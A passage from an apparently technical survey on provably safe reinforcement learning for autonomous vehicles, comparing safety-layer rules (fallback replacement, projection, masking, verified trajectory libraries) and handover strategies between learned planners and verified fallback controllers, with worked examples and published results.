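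If the planner proposes an offset of 0.1 metres, the nearest safe offset is 1.8 metres, but if it then proposes −0.1 metres, the nearest is −1.8 metres. A change of 0.2 metres in the plan has moved the corrected path by 3.6 metres. A planner whose proposals waver around zero could make the car steer alternately left and right until it is too close to the crate to pass on either side. The car would still be safe, but it would have to brake for a crate it could easily have passed.

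The gap in the middle also causes a solver designed for convex sets to fail. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Here, the average of a safe path to the left of the crate and a safe path to the right goes through the crate.

A builder can avoid both problems by choosing a side first and projecting within it, much as Pek's layer selects a side before optimizing a fail-safe manoeuvre. To stop the flipping, the layer also has to store the chosen side. It could, for example, change sides only if the other side is at least a metre closer to the proposal or the current side is no longer safe.

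### Projection onto reachable sets

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) handle such split sets directly in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*. Their method computes where the car could go under all permitted commands at once and tracks which command leads where.

It does this with polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a convex shape made of a centre point plus multiples of fixed vectors, where each multiplier lies between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the multipliers, so it can represent curved and non-convex shapes. Some of the multipliers, written α, encode the command, and the rest represent disturbances and approximation errors.

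In the crate example, suppose the car passes at an offset of 3α metres, give or take 0.2 metres. To keep 1.8 metres away whatever the error, α has to be at least 0.67 or at most −0.67. In general, each correction takes three steps:

1. The layer finds every time interval in which the reachable set overlaps an area that other road users might occupy.
2. It turns each overlap into conditions on α. The car avoids an area bounded by straight edges if it stays beyond at least one of those edges, so the solver uses variables that can only be 0 or 1 to select an edge.
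3. It finds the α that meets all the conditions and is closest to the planner's.

This finds the nearest safe command even when the safe set has several parts. It doesn't prevent flipping between those parts, because the objective doesn't account for the previous choice.

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenes for testing motion planners. Their learned planner had trained without the layer, and the layer allowed for every lawful movement of the other vehicles:

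| | Collisions | Goals reached | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 10 | 1,907 | – |
| With projection | 0 | 1,925 | 43 ms |
| With projection, similar conditions merged | 0 | 1,924 | 35 ms |

In one scene, the planner changed lanes too early and hit a truck in the next lane. With projection, the car changed lanes slightly later and reached its goal. Across all scenes, the car reached its goal 18 more times with projection than without. The ten prevented collisions can explain at most ten of these, so small corrections must also have helped in some other scenes.

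The experiments had no collisions, but this does not prove that the vehicle would stay safe indefinitely, because the layer checked plans only 0.8 seconds ahead. To ensure safety indefinitely, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or making each plan end in a safe stop.

An average of 43 milliseconds is well within the 0.4 seconds between plans. But problems with 0-or-1 variables can take far longer in the worst case, so the layer may sometimes miss its deadline. For a simulated drone with a convex safe set, the problem had no such variables and took 4 milliseconds to solve. Keeping only the largest convex part of the safe set gives the same advantage on the road, but the layer then rejects more safe actions. On a real one-tenth-scale car, solving took 0.14 seconds on average. The layer steered the car around an obstacle that the planner alone had hit, though at no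 more than 0.5 m/s.

A simpler method by Shao and colleagues draws random actions near the planner's and executes the closest one that passes the check. Kochdumper and colleagues compared this random search with exact projection on a simulated drone flying through 100 tunnels full of obstacles. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with projection and 1.22 m/s with random search. Because projection is much harder to compute and the gain is modest, a builder could reasonably try random search first.

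### Masking continuous commands

A mask can simply delete entries from a list, but a steering angle has no list. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, therefore squeeze the whole range of actions into the safe part. Their ray mask moves each action a towards the centre c of the safe set:

a_safe = c + (λ_safe/λ_all)·(a − c)

Here λ_safe and λ_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range.

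In the lorry example, suppose entry times can range from 0 to 5 seconds and the safe range is 2 to 5, with its centre at 3.5. The ray mask changes the unsafe proposal of 1 second to 2.4 seconds, but it also changes a safe proposal of 2.5 seconds to 3.1. Because it would alter the safe plans of a planner trained without it, the mask is better suited to planners that train with it.

The distributional mask avoids this distortion. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the safe ones, as masking does for a list of actions. Sampling from this distribution requires a random walk whose number of steps grows with the cube of the number of action variables. On a simulated walking robot with six action variables, the computation took about 170 times as long as without a mask, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask. A planner that outputs only steering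 and acceleration would need 8 steps per action instead of 216.

These masks require a convex safe set. The crate splits the safe set into two parts, and the centre between them is the crate. Stolz and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Even a convex set can take too long to construct. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) avoid constructing the set of safe actions. They instead require every possible next state to lie inside a known set of safe states. For zonotopes, they can test a sufficient condition for this with linear constraints.

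There is little evidence on masking for driving. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that most studies either use tasks other than driving or apply fixed masks that do not depend on the car's current state. Its own mask depends on the state, but it removes combinations of steering and throttle that the car cannot physically follow, so the remaining commands can still cause a collision.

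### A benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three rules on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and keeping a quadrotor drone at a fixed point. The drone could move only in a vertical plane. The researchers used five learning algorithms (two versions of PPO, plus TD3, SAC and DQN) with ten training runs each. All the rules used the same set of safe states, which they had computed in advance.

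No protected planner ever violated the safety limits. On average over the five algorithms, replacement by a random safe action earned the highest reward in the quadrotor task. The order varied a lot between algorithms, however, as three of them show. The values are average rewards after training, and values closer to zero are better:

| | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, list of actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
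| No safety layer | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Replacement, fallback | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Masking was the worst of the four with one algorithm and the best with another. On the pendulum, nearly all versions did about equally well. These results come from planners trained without a penalty for being corrected. Adding one improved the results of both replacement and projection.

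In both tasks the aim is to stay in one place, with no road or traffic. A random safe action near a hovering position is usually a small movement, but on a motorway it could be a hard swerve or a pointless stop. The result is therefore a weak reason to use random replacement in a car.

By contrast, Stolz and colleagues found that all three of their masks clearly beat random replacement in a task where a moving point had to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. On two quadrotor tasks, masking and replacement performed about equally well. The obstacle result is probably more relevant to driving, since steering around an obstacle is closer to driving than hovering is, but the experiments used only one learning algorithm.

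Krasowski and colleagues' practical advice depends less on these scores. They found replacement by a fallback the easiest method to implement for continuous actions, and masking easy to implement when actions are chosen from a list. They advise against projection, which is complex and prone to numerical failures, unless the builder already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. This advice seems sensible for cars too, except that frequent fallback braking is a bigger problem in traffic than in a laboratory task.

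### A library of verified trajectories

Generative planners can propose several quite different trajectories for the same situation. Nath and colleagues keep some of this variety by verifying a collection of the planner's own trajectories in advance. They build the library offline:

1. They draw a trajectory from the planner and discard it if it hits an obstacle.
2. A verification tool computes all the states the robot could pass through while a small neural controller follows this trajectory. The calculation covers a whole region of starting states and all disturbances up to a fixed limit.
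3. If all these states are safe and the last ones lie in the goal area, the trajectory goes into the library.

Online, the planner generates a new trajectory, and the system projects it onto a finite list of stored trajectories, following the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to it. The tool has to analyse only one network, the controller, which had two hidden layers of 8 neurons in most of the tests.

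In one test, a simulated drone had to fly past an obstacle. When it followed the planner's trajectories directly, 78.5% of 126 flights were safe, compared with 94.4% when it used the small controller. Every trajectory in the library is proven safe, as long as the drone starts in the verified region and the model holds. Verification was also better than random testing at finding rare failures. For one trajectory, a million simulations produced only seven collisions, while the verification tool immediately showed that it could not rule out a collision.

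The system replaces every plan, including safe ones, so the library has to be large enough to contain a trajectory similar to each one. Suppose each draw from the planner has probability p of being close enough to the desired trajectory. Nath and colleagues prove, for a system without disturbances, that after C draws the library contains a close match with probability at least 1 − e^(−pC). If p is 5%, 60 draws are enough for 95% confidence. A rare manoeuvre with p = 0.1% needs about 3,000. Verification took about two minutes per trajectory for this drone, so verifying 3,000 would take about four days on their desktop computer. For a drone moving in three dimensions, verifying a single trajectory took 36 minutes.

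Nath and colleagues tested the method on drones and a small wheeled robot among fixed obstacles. Rechecking stored results against a new arrangement of obstacles took about 0.12 seconds, which suggests that a car could recheck its library against predicted traffic in each cycle. It would still need a fail-safe manoeuvre for cycles in which no stored trajectory passes, because each proof holds only until the end of its trajectory. In one test, the planner proposed paths both above and below the obstacle, but the drone selected a path only once per flight. A car that selected again every half-second could switch back and forth between two sides of an obstacle, so it would also have to remember which side it had chosen.

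### Matching the rule to the planner

The rules can be combined, for example by projecting when the solver finishes in time and calling the fallback when it doesn't. Which of them a builder can use depends mainly on the planner's output, the time available and the shape of the safe set:

| Rule | Planner's output | Computing time | Form of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fallback | Any output the checker can evaluate | One check per cycle, plus keeping the fallback ready | One verified action is enough |
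| Replacement by a random safe action | List of manoeuvres or continuous commands | Depends on how quickly the layer can find safe actions | Any set the layer can draw from |
| Projection onto a convex set | Commands or trajectories with a meaningful distance | Usually milliseconds | Convex |
| Projection with 0-or-1 variables | Same as for a convex set | About 40 ms on average in CommonRoad, possibly far longer | May have several separate parts |
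| Masking a list | Scores or probabilities for a few manoeuvres | One check per manoeuvre | Any subset of the list |
| Masking continuous commands | Commands, preferably from a planner trained with the mask | Finding the set, plus a short calculation for the ray mask | Convex, with a known centre |
| Verified library | Whole trajectories | Minutes or more per trajectory offline, a quick search online | Finite list, valid for known starting states and obstacles |

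## Passing control to the fallback controller and back

Once the fallback controller has taken over, the safety layer needs a rule for when to return control to the learned planner. The proof by induction allows any pattern of handovers, because every action the car executes either passed the check or came from the verified fallback. A poor handover rule won't cause collisions as long as the proof's conditions hold, but it can make the car sway, lurch or remain stopped.

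### How two stable controllers can fail together

A controller is stable if it brings the car back to steady driving after a disturbance. Switching between two stable controllers can still make an error grow. Suppose a car is x units from the lane centre and y units off its proper heading. In one step, controller A turns the errors (x, y) into (2y, 0), and controller B turns them into (0, 2x). Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with B, errors of (1, 0) become (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keep doubling, because each controller leaves the kind of error that the other amplifies. A sound checker would stop this growth before the car left the safe set, but the car could still swing from side to side within it.

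Control can also switch back and forth because the two controllers aim for different following distances. Suppose the planner drives 2 m/s faster than the car ahead, the fallback drives 2 m/s slower, and control switches at a gap of 20 metres. The safety layer selects a controller every 0.1 seconds, during which the gap changes by 0.2 metres. The planner closes the gap from 20.1 to 19.9 metres, the fallback opens it to 20.1 again, and control can switch in almost every cycle.

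The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using two thresholds instead of one. If the fallback takes over below 20 metres and gives control back only above 25, each controller has to cover 5 metres at 2 m/s, so a full cycle takes about 5 seconds. These figures assume that the car changes speed instantly. At a more realistic 4 m/s², each change between the two speeds takes a second:

| Time for a full cycle | One threshold at 20 m | Thresholds at 20 m and 25 m |
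|---|---|---|
| Speed changes instantly | 0.2 s | 5 s |
| Speed changes at 4 m/s² | 2 s | 7 s |

With one threshold, the more realistic car never holds a steady speed. It alternates between one second of braking and one second of accelerating, both at 4 m/s².

The builder must add the extra 5 metres to the threshold for returning control, because lowering the takeover threshold would be unsafe. This makes the average gap longer. Hysteresis also slows the cycle without ending it, because the planner still plans a shorter gap than the layer allows. A barrier-function filter could end the cycle by holding the car near the limit.

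### The dwell-time condition

Control theorists describe how long a controller must stay in charge with a dwell time. Let V be a measure of how far the car is from steady driving, defined separately for each controller. While a controller is in charge, its own V shrinks at a rate of at least λ. At a handover, the new controller's V may be up to μ times as large as the old one's. After N handovers in t seconds,

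V(t) ≤ μ^N · e^(−λt) · V(0)

The right-hand side shrinks in the long run if the average time between handovers is longer than

τ = ln(μ)/λ

With a growth factor of μ = 4 per handover and a decay of λ = 0.5 per second, τ is 1.39/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. The bound grows by 47% between handovers if they are 2 seconds apart and shrinks by 46% if they are 4 seconds apart. Because the condition applies to the average interval, a few quick handovers do not violate it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still be stable.

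Enforcing this by making each controller stay in charge for at least 2.8 seconds would be dangerous for the planner, because the layer must be able to overrule an unverified planner in every cycle. Suppose the planner has just regained control at a gap of 25 metres and keeps driving at 22 m/s, and the leader then brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s². If the layer had to wait 2.8 seconds before intervening, the car would hit the leader after 2.3 seconds, with a speed difference of about 20 m/s.

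Requiring the fallback to keep control for a minimum time is safe, because it can keep the car safe for as long as necessary. This minimum has to be longer than τ, because the planner may fail the check immediately after each return. A minimum of T seconds therefore allows up to two handovers every T seconds, so an average of 2.8 seconds between handovers requires a minimum of about 5.5 seconds. This also assumes that the planner doesn't increase V while it drives, which nobody has proved for a neural network.

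A long minimum stay also suits some fallbacks better than others. In the earlier car-following example, the planner regained control after half a second of braking. With a minimum stay of 5.5 seconds, full braking would have stopped the car in its lane.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. Only the fallback has to keep control for a minimum time once it takes over. To set that minimum, the team simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, and took the longest time it needed to settle from any state in its safe region. This was 12.45 seconds, so the fallback keeps control for at least that long even when it settles sooner.

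On a simulated square track, the learned planner alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed up to 1.38 metres from the path. With the layer, the robot strayed no more than 0.71 metres, but its average speed fell to 0.49 m/s, the same as the fallback's. The fallback covers about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, and the sides of the square were 7.5 to 10 metres long, so the planner probably had little time to drive before the next corner. On a gently curving track, where the planner stayed close to the path, the layer barely slowed the robot.

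With the safety layer in place, an undertrained planner strayed up to 0.94 metres, which is within the limit but more than the worst case of 0.68 metres in the earlier simulations. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to sharp corners that the simulations didn't cover. A minimum stay in the fallback controller based on those simulations could be too short for the same reason.

### Blending the two commands

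An alternative is to mix the two controllers' commands and shift the weights gradually, as *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes. This makes the handover smoother but harder to verify. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, who review such designs in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), point out that conflicting commands can cancel each other. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of the two safe paths can lead straight into it. The proof for the fallback doesn't cover the blended command, so the safety layer would have to check that command as well.

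### When to give control back

The original Simplex systems required someone to re-enable the planner by hand. A car in traffic can't wait for that, so it needs an automatic rule for returning control to the planner. That rule has to be stricter than the reverse of the takeover rule, or control will switch back and forth between the planner and the fallback controller, as it did at 20 metres.

Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the planner in their Neural Simplex work. The first simulates the planner for a number of steps ahead and returns control if it would pass the check at every step. The second returns control once the system is far enough from the states in which the fallback would take over. (Their general formula uses the largest distance to any such state, which must be a mistake for the smallest.) Their rover uses a version of the distance rule. At its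 top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over when the nearest obstacle is less than 0.41 metres away, and the planner gets control back at 0.81 metres. The 0.4-metre difference is how far the rover travels in five time steps at top speed.

The simulation rule takes the planner's actual behaviour into account, so it can return control sooner. But it is hard to apply to an end-to-end driver because it requires generating the camera images the car would see over the next few seconds, whereas the distance rule needs only the current state.

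A stricter rule, which Phan and colleagues attribute to Desai and others, is to compute every state the system could reach in the next two time steps, whatever the planner does, and return control only if all of them are safe. This proves safety over those two steps, but it allows for the worst the planner could do, so the fallback controller drives for longer.

The choice between these rules doesn't affect safety, as long as control never returns to the planner in a state where its next action would fail the check. A builder can therefore tune the return rule for comfort and progress without redoing the safety proof.

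Jäger and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed stay of 12.45 seconds with a condition on the robot's state. They compute a region around the path, V ≤ c, in which the fallback provably converges, and return control to the learned planner when V ≤ α·c for some α below 1. In idealized simulations with a newer fallback, recovery took about 2.5 seconds on average. They argue that the condition makes dwell times unnecessary, because V keeps falling under any switching inside the region. That holds if every controller reduces V, but nobody has shown that the learned planner does. The planner is instead limited by the check on its next action. The value of α made no systematic difference in their tests.

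### Retraining the planner before it returns

Waiting doesn't remove the fault that caused the takeover, so Phan and colleagues also retrain the planner while the fallback drives. The planner runs in shadow mode, where it keeps proposing actions but the rover doesn't execute them. A simulation computes where each action would have led, and the training algorithm penalizes actions that would have failed the check.

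In 10,000 simulated runs, the fallback took over in 456 and drove for 70,974 time steps in total, each of which produced one training update. The researchers then tested the planner without the layer from 1,000 starting positions. In 100 runs before retraining and 8 afterwards, the planner proposed an action that would have failed the check. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less than these roughly 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had met.

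The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the gain may be specific to that course. A car would also collect this data slowly. The rover's fallback drove for about two hours in total, and a car whose fallback acts for a second or two at a time would need several thousand takeovers to match that. If the network changes on the road, the safety proof would still hold, but the manufacturer's earlier measurements of comfort and progress would no longer apply. A manufacturer could instead collect shadow-mode data from many cars, retrain the planner centrally and test it before release.

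### Simplex-Drive and a one-fifth-scale vehicle

Simplex-Drive, described by Chen, Sun and colleagues in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2021), applies two-way handovers to lane changes. It combines a reinforcement-learning planner with a fallback based on velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision with another moving object, so the fallback chooses a velocity outside all such sets. A separate mode manager, which they verified, switches control between the planner and the fallback according to safety conditions.

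Chen and colleagues formally prove that the combination is correct. In simulated lane changes in dense traffic, the car always remained safe without losing performance, even when the planner's actions led away from safe states. The basic velocity-obstacle method assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and direction, so any proof built on it has to allow for drivers who brake or swerve.

Tests on physical vehicles are less common. The fallback in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, by Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, builds on a formally verified design for aircraft. The main planner combines jerk, progress and distance from obstacles in a single score, so it sometimes leaves a thin safety margin to make more progress. The fallback takes over only in critical states, where just a few actions are still guaranteed to avoid a collision.

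Genin and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a vehicle one-fifth the size of a car, with obstacles that included pedestrians and other vehicles. The team reports significantly fewer collisions in demanding simulations. A proof rules out every collision while its conditions hold, so this result supports the design more than it confirms the proof.

### Enlarging the region in which the planner may drive

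Many takeovers are unnecessary because the layer knows only part of the region from which the fallback can keep the car safe. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, enlarge the known region during operation. When the planner proposes an action that would leave it, the layer goes through these steps:

1. It computes which states the fallback could reach from the new state. If all are safe and lead back into the known region, or into a new set that the fallback never leaves, the layer adds them and lets the planner continue.
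2. Otherwise it searches for a patch, a short sequence of actions that leads back into the known region. If it finds one, it adds the patch to the fallback.
3. If both steps fail, the fallback takes over.

Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method with a simulated car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, each new proof took less than a second, and a simple check without a proof took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap required many proofs, but later laps needed only around 40 each. If a proof takes too long for the control cycle, the fallback controller can drive in the meantime, and the safety layer can use the result next time. Searching for patches took 4 to 18 hours for ten laps, so they recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment.

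Each proof covers the new state and a small box of states around it. Larger boxes require fewer proofs, but more of them fail. Making the boxes four times as wide reduced the number of successful proofs over 7.5 laps from 2,945 to 803 and increased the number of takeovers from 123 to 268.

A racetrack suits this method because it looks the same on every lap. In traffic, a stored proof would also depend on where the other road users are, so a car could rarely reuse it. The simulated car could change speed instantly, which makes the fallback's task easier.

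A larger region doesn't stop the rapid switching, either. In a second experiment, the system controlled two connected water tanks, and the advanced controller always let in as much water as it could. The layer extended the region a few times, but the advanced controller still drove the system to the new boundary, and control then switched rapidly between the two controllers with the tanks almost full.

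### The state the planner inherits

Even if control returns to the planner at the right time, the planner's inputs may be out of date. Many planners use the last few seconds of motion as input, so one that stopped running during the takeover may treat a stationary car as still travelling at 20 m/s. Running the planner in shadow mode keeps its inputs current. Its new trajectory must also start from the car's actual position, speed and acceleration, rather than those predicted by its earlier plan.

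The fallback controller may leave the car in a position unlike any in the training data. In the van example, the car braked fully and stopped 5 metres behind the van. Human drivers usually slow down earlier and pull out from farther back, so an imitation-trained planner may have few examples of what to do next. If so, its first proposals are likely to be poor.

The planner may also repeat the rejected plan. If the scene hasn't changed, a deterministic planner will again propose to swing out past the van. The crest still hides the oncoming traffic, so the checker will reject the plan again, and the car may stand there indefinitely. The rover's fallback avoids this by turning to a random safe heading after it stops and driving until the return condition holds, so the planner starts from a different place. A car can't turn on the spot, but its fallback could edge forward until the sensors cover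 more of the road. The layer could also report the violated constraint to the planner, as *Synergistic Simplex* does, or request another plan.

### Graded fallbacks

A layer with several fallbacks can often avoid emergency braking. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) organizes the fallbacks in an arbitration graph, a hierarchy of driving behaviours in which components called arbitrators choose what the car does. Each behaviour, such as following the lane or changing to the left lane, has one condition for starting and another for continuing. An arbitrator ranks the behaviours that are currently possible and executes the highest-ranked one that passes the check.

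In their version for cars, each behaviour provides both a trajectory and a fail-safe trajectory, much as in Pek's layer. If the preferred behaviour fails the check, the car tries these options in turn:

1. The next-best behaviour, for example staying in the lane instead of changing lanes.
2. The rest of the last planned trajectory, which can bridge a brief fault in the planner.
3. The stored fail-safe trajectory.
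4. An emergency stop, which the car executes without a check.

The guarantee doesn't cover the emergency stop, which can only limit the damage once the assumptions behind the fail-safe trajectory no longer hold.

In a simulated test, Spieker and colleagues deliberately made the condition for starting a lane change too permissive. Without the check, the car began to change lanes at 1.9 seconds although a faster vehicle was close behind in the other lane, and the two collided at 5.3 seconds. With the check, the car stayed in its lane, slowed down, and waited for the other vehicle to pass. A learned planner could be one of the behaviours, with a more conservative one below it. Because the conditions for starting and continuing a manoeuvre are separate, the builder can also add hysteresis by making the starting condition stricter.

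A safety layer with more than one fallback could keep switching back and forth between them. The robot in Jäger et al. (2026) has two versions of the same path-following fallback. The slower one can recover from more states, while the faster one gets back to the path sooner. The layer may switch only to a fallback with a shorter worst-case recovery time, which prevents repeated back-and-forth switching. In idealized simulations, the main controller could stray farther before a takeover with both fallbacks than with either alone.

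On the real robot, the pair was less reliable. When the layer predicted the robot's motion 0.5 seconds ahead, each fallback alone kept the robot within 1 metre of a circular path. With both, the robot exceeded this limit by up to 11 centimetres in 3 of 43 interventions. These violations occurred when the layer switched directly to the faster fallback. Predicting 0.75 seconds ahead prevented all violations. Predicting 0.05 seconds ahead had been enough in the idealized simulations, but on the real robot it allowed deviations of up to 11 metres.

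Predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, the layer then protected a neural network that had learned from human driving. Excluding interventions at the start and end of the outdoor course, the layer intervened about once per run over three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds each time. Such short interventions are encouraging, but three runs without other traffic are little evidence.

### Returning the car to states the planner can handle

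Recoverability Policy Editing, a method from November 2026, aims for states that the planner already handles well, whereas most fallbacks aim for any safe state, whether or not the planner can drive on from it. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) define the planner's feasible set as the states from which the planner alone would keep the car safe forever. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some sequence of corrections would bring the car safely back into it.

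The car executes π(s) + g(s)·δ(s), where π(s) is the original planner's output and δ(s) is a correction from a second network. The gate g(s) is 1 while the correction is active and 0 otherwise. Two more networks control the gate by estimating the feasibility F, which is near 1 if the planner would stay safe, and the recoverability G, which is higher the sooner the car can get back. The gate switches to 1 when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and returns to 0 when F rises above 0.9. The gap between the two F thresholds provides hysteresis.

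Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. In 244 of them, the original planner collided or left the drivable area. For comparison, they also retrained the whole planner by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios used to train the correction:

| | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | – | – | 244 |
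| With Recoverability Policy Editing | 117 | 13 | 140 |
| Whole planner retrained | 111 | 593 | 726 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which counts the 117 repaired scenarios but not the 13 new failures. Subtracting those failures leaves a net reduction of 43%, which is still large. The comparison with retraining is more striking, since retraining repaired almost as many scenarios but tripled the total number of failures. In scenarios that were already safe, the correction changed average driving scores by less than half a point out of 100.

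In one scenario, the car approached a red light while another vehicle pulled out from the side. Under the original planner, the car braked and collided. With the correction, which intervened three times within 4.2 seconds for less than a second each time, it sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and passed the other vehicle with a gap of 0.53 metres. Without either of the first two interventions, it would have crashed. Control can therefore switch six times in about four seconds even with widely separated thresholds, because the estimates change quickly. A checker with traffic rules might well reject speeding up towards a red light. The other vehicle followed its recorded path and could not react.

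Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or the recoverable set. The proof assumes that both sets are known exactly and that the car and traffic move deterministically. In practice, neural networks estimate the sets, and the feasibility network learned from simulated drives of limited length, so a drive that ended just before a crash would count as safe. Relying on unverified networks for the check weakens the guarantee considerably, as it would in any safety layer, and 140 failures remained.

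The method also does nothing in states from which the car could stop safely but could not return to the feasible set. In a simple motorway example, this happens at some positions on the slip road. A suitable controller could keep the car safe there, but the gate stays closed and the original planner keeps driving, whereas an ordinary fallback would at least try to stop the car.

A builder could combine the two approaches by using a verified checker to decide when the fallback takes over and the feasibility network only to decide when the planner regains control. Every action the planner proposes would still have to pass the check, so a network error could return control too early or too late, but could not lead to an unverified action.

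## Training the planner with or without the layer

A developer can train the planner on its own and add the safety layer at deployment, or keep the layer active throughout training. The proof by induction holds either way. The choice affects how well the car drives, how often the layer intervenes, and what happens if the layer fails.

### What the planner experiences in training

A planner trained by reinforcement learning without the layer crashes often in simulation, and it learns to avoid crashing because crashes reduce its reward. But it never experiences an intervention, so it gets no practice in continuing to drive after the layer intervenes.

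A planner trained with the layer experiences its interventions during training. If the layer forces a full stop behind a parked van, the delay reduces the reward, so the planner can learn to slow down earlier. Training also wastes less time on crashes. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), agents that train behind a filter need less experience because they explore only safe states, and they sometimes end up performing better.

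The drawback of training with the layer is that the planner is never exposed to the consequences of an unsafe proposal. If it proposes to keep driving at 20 m/s towards the van, the layer brakes and the car stops safely, so the planner doesn't learn from that outcome to brake by itself.

### A flat reward beyond the safe limit

Suppose an action is a single number a, the reward is highest at a = 3, and the layer projects every proposal above 1 back to 1. The planner then earns

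reward(a) = −(min(a, 1) − 3)²

Proposals of 1.5, 2 and 5 are all executed as 1 and receive a reward of −4. This kind of reinforcement learning improves a planner by following the slope of the reward, but the reward is flat for proposals above 1.

In this example the car still takes the best safe action, which is 1. The only drawback is that the layer has to intervene every time. The flat region is a bigger problem when the best action is itself safe. If the reward were highest at 0.5, every proposal above 1 would get a reward of −0.25, and a planner that started at 2 would get no indication that a lower value is better.

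Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. In their example with a simulated quadrotor, the best action was safe, but training never moved the planner's proposals into the safe set, and even after projection the quadrotor would not have executed the best action. With several action variables, only the slope perpendicular to the edge of the safe set disappears, so a planner that proposes acceleration over the limit can still learn to steer.

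The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

w·(proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, a proposal of 2 now earns 1 less than a proposal of 1, so training lowers the proposal towards the limit. If the best action is 0.5, the ordinary reward then lowers it the rest of the way. A fixed penalty for every intervention works less well, since proposals of 2 and 5 would still earn the same. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none.

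A high weight w could make a car leave needlessly large gaps, because the planner also learns to avoid states in which corrections are likely. In Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum task, large weights sometimes reduced performance considerably. In a navigation task where the best route passed close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the performance of one of the two algorithms. Dense traffic probably resembles the navigation task more than the pendulum task.

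### Learning from the proposed or the executed action

After each training step, the algorithm records an action and the reward that followed. When the layer has changed the planner's action, the builder has to choose whether to record the original action or the changed one.

Recording the proposed action treats the layer as part of the environment, like the road or the tyres, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward of each action. A perfectly accurate critic would estimate the same future reward for every proposed action above the limit. Real critics are inaccurate, and their errors can help by leaving some slope in the estimates there.

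Recording the executed action gives the critic correct information about safe actions. But if the planner proposes 5 and the layer changes it to 1, only 1 is recorded, so the data include nothing about proposing 5. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared several arrangements on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Among the arrangements with an active layer, recording the proposed action and penalizing interventions worked best.

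A more complex option is to make the layer the last stage of the planner and compute gradients through it. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the proposed action is then the effect of the executed action on the reward, multiplied by the effect of the proposed action on the executed one. The second factor is zero for every proposal above the limit, however inaccurate the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the layer is treated as part of the environment or part of the planner. The two versions also produce identical training updates for algorithms that choose actions at random and whose critic rates only states. For an algorithm with a deterministic planner and no penalty, the environment version usually did better, and several runs of the planner version failed to converge. With a suitable correction term, the planner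 version matched or beat the environment version, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For most developers, the environment version with a penalty is the sensible place to start.

### When the layer costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that a safety layer active during training need not limit how good the planner can become, provided the layer is permissive enough. Many researchers have assumed that such a layer always limits the planner.

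Their theorem requires a perfect filter. Let Ω* be the set of all invariably safe states. A perfect filter always executes an action that keeps the car in Ω*, and it never changes a proposal that would do so anyway. It therefore makes no unnecessary interventions at all. The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Under these conditions:

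1. The car stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the planner proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges with the filter in place.
3. If the planner comes within ε of the best reward achievable behind the filter, then planner and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The third claim holds because a policy that takes only safe actions passes through the filter unchanged, so the best reward with the filter is at least that of the best safe policy. And since any planner combined with the filter takes only safe actions, it can't do better than that policy.

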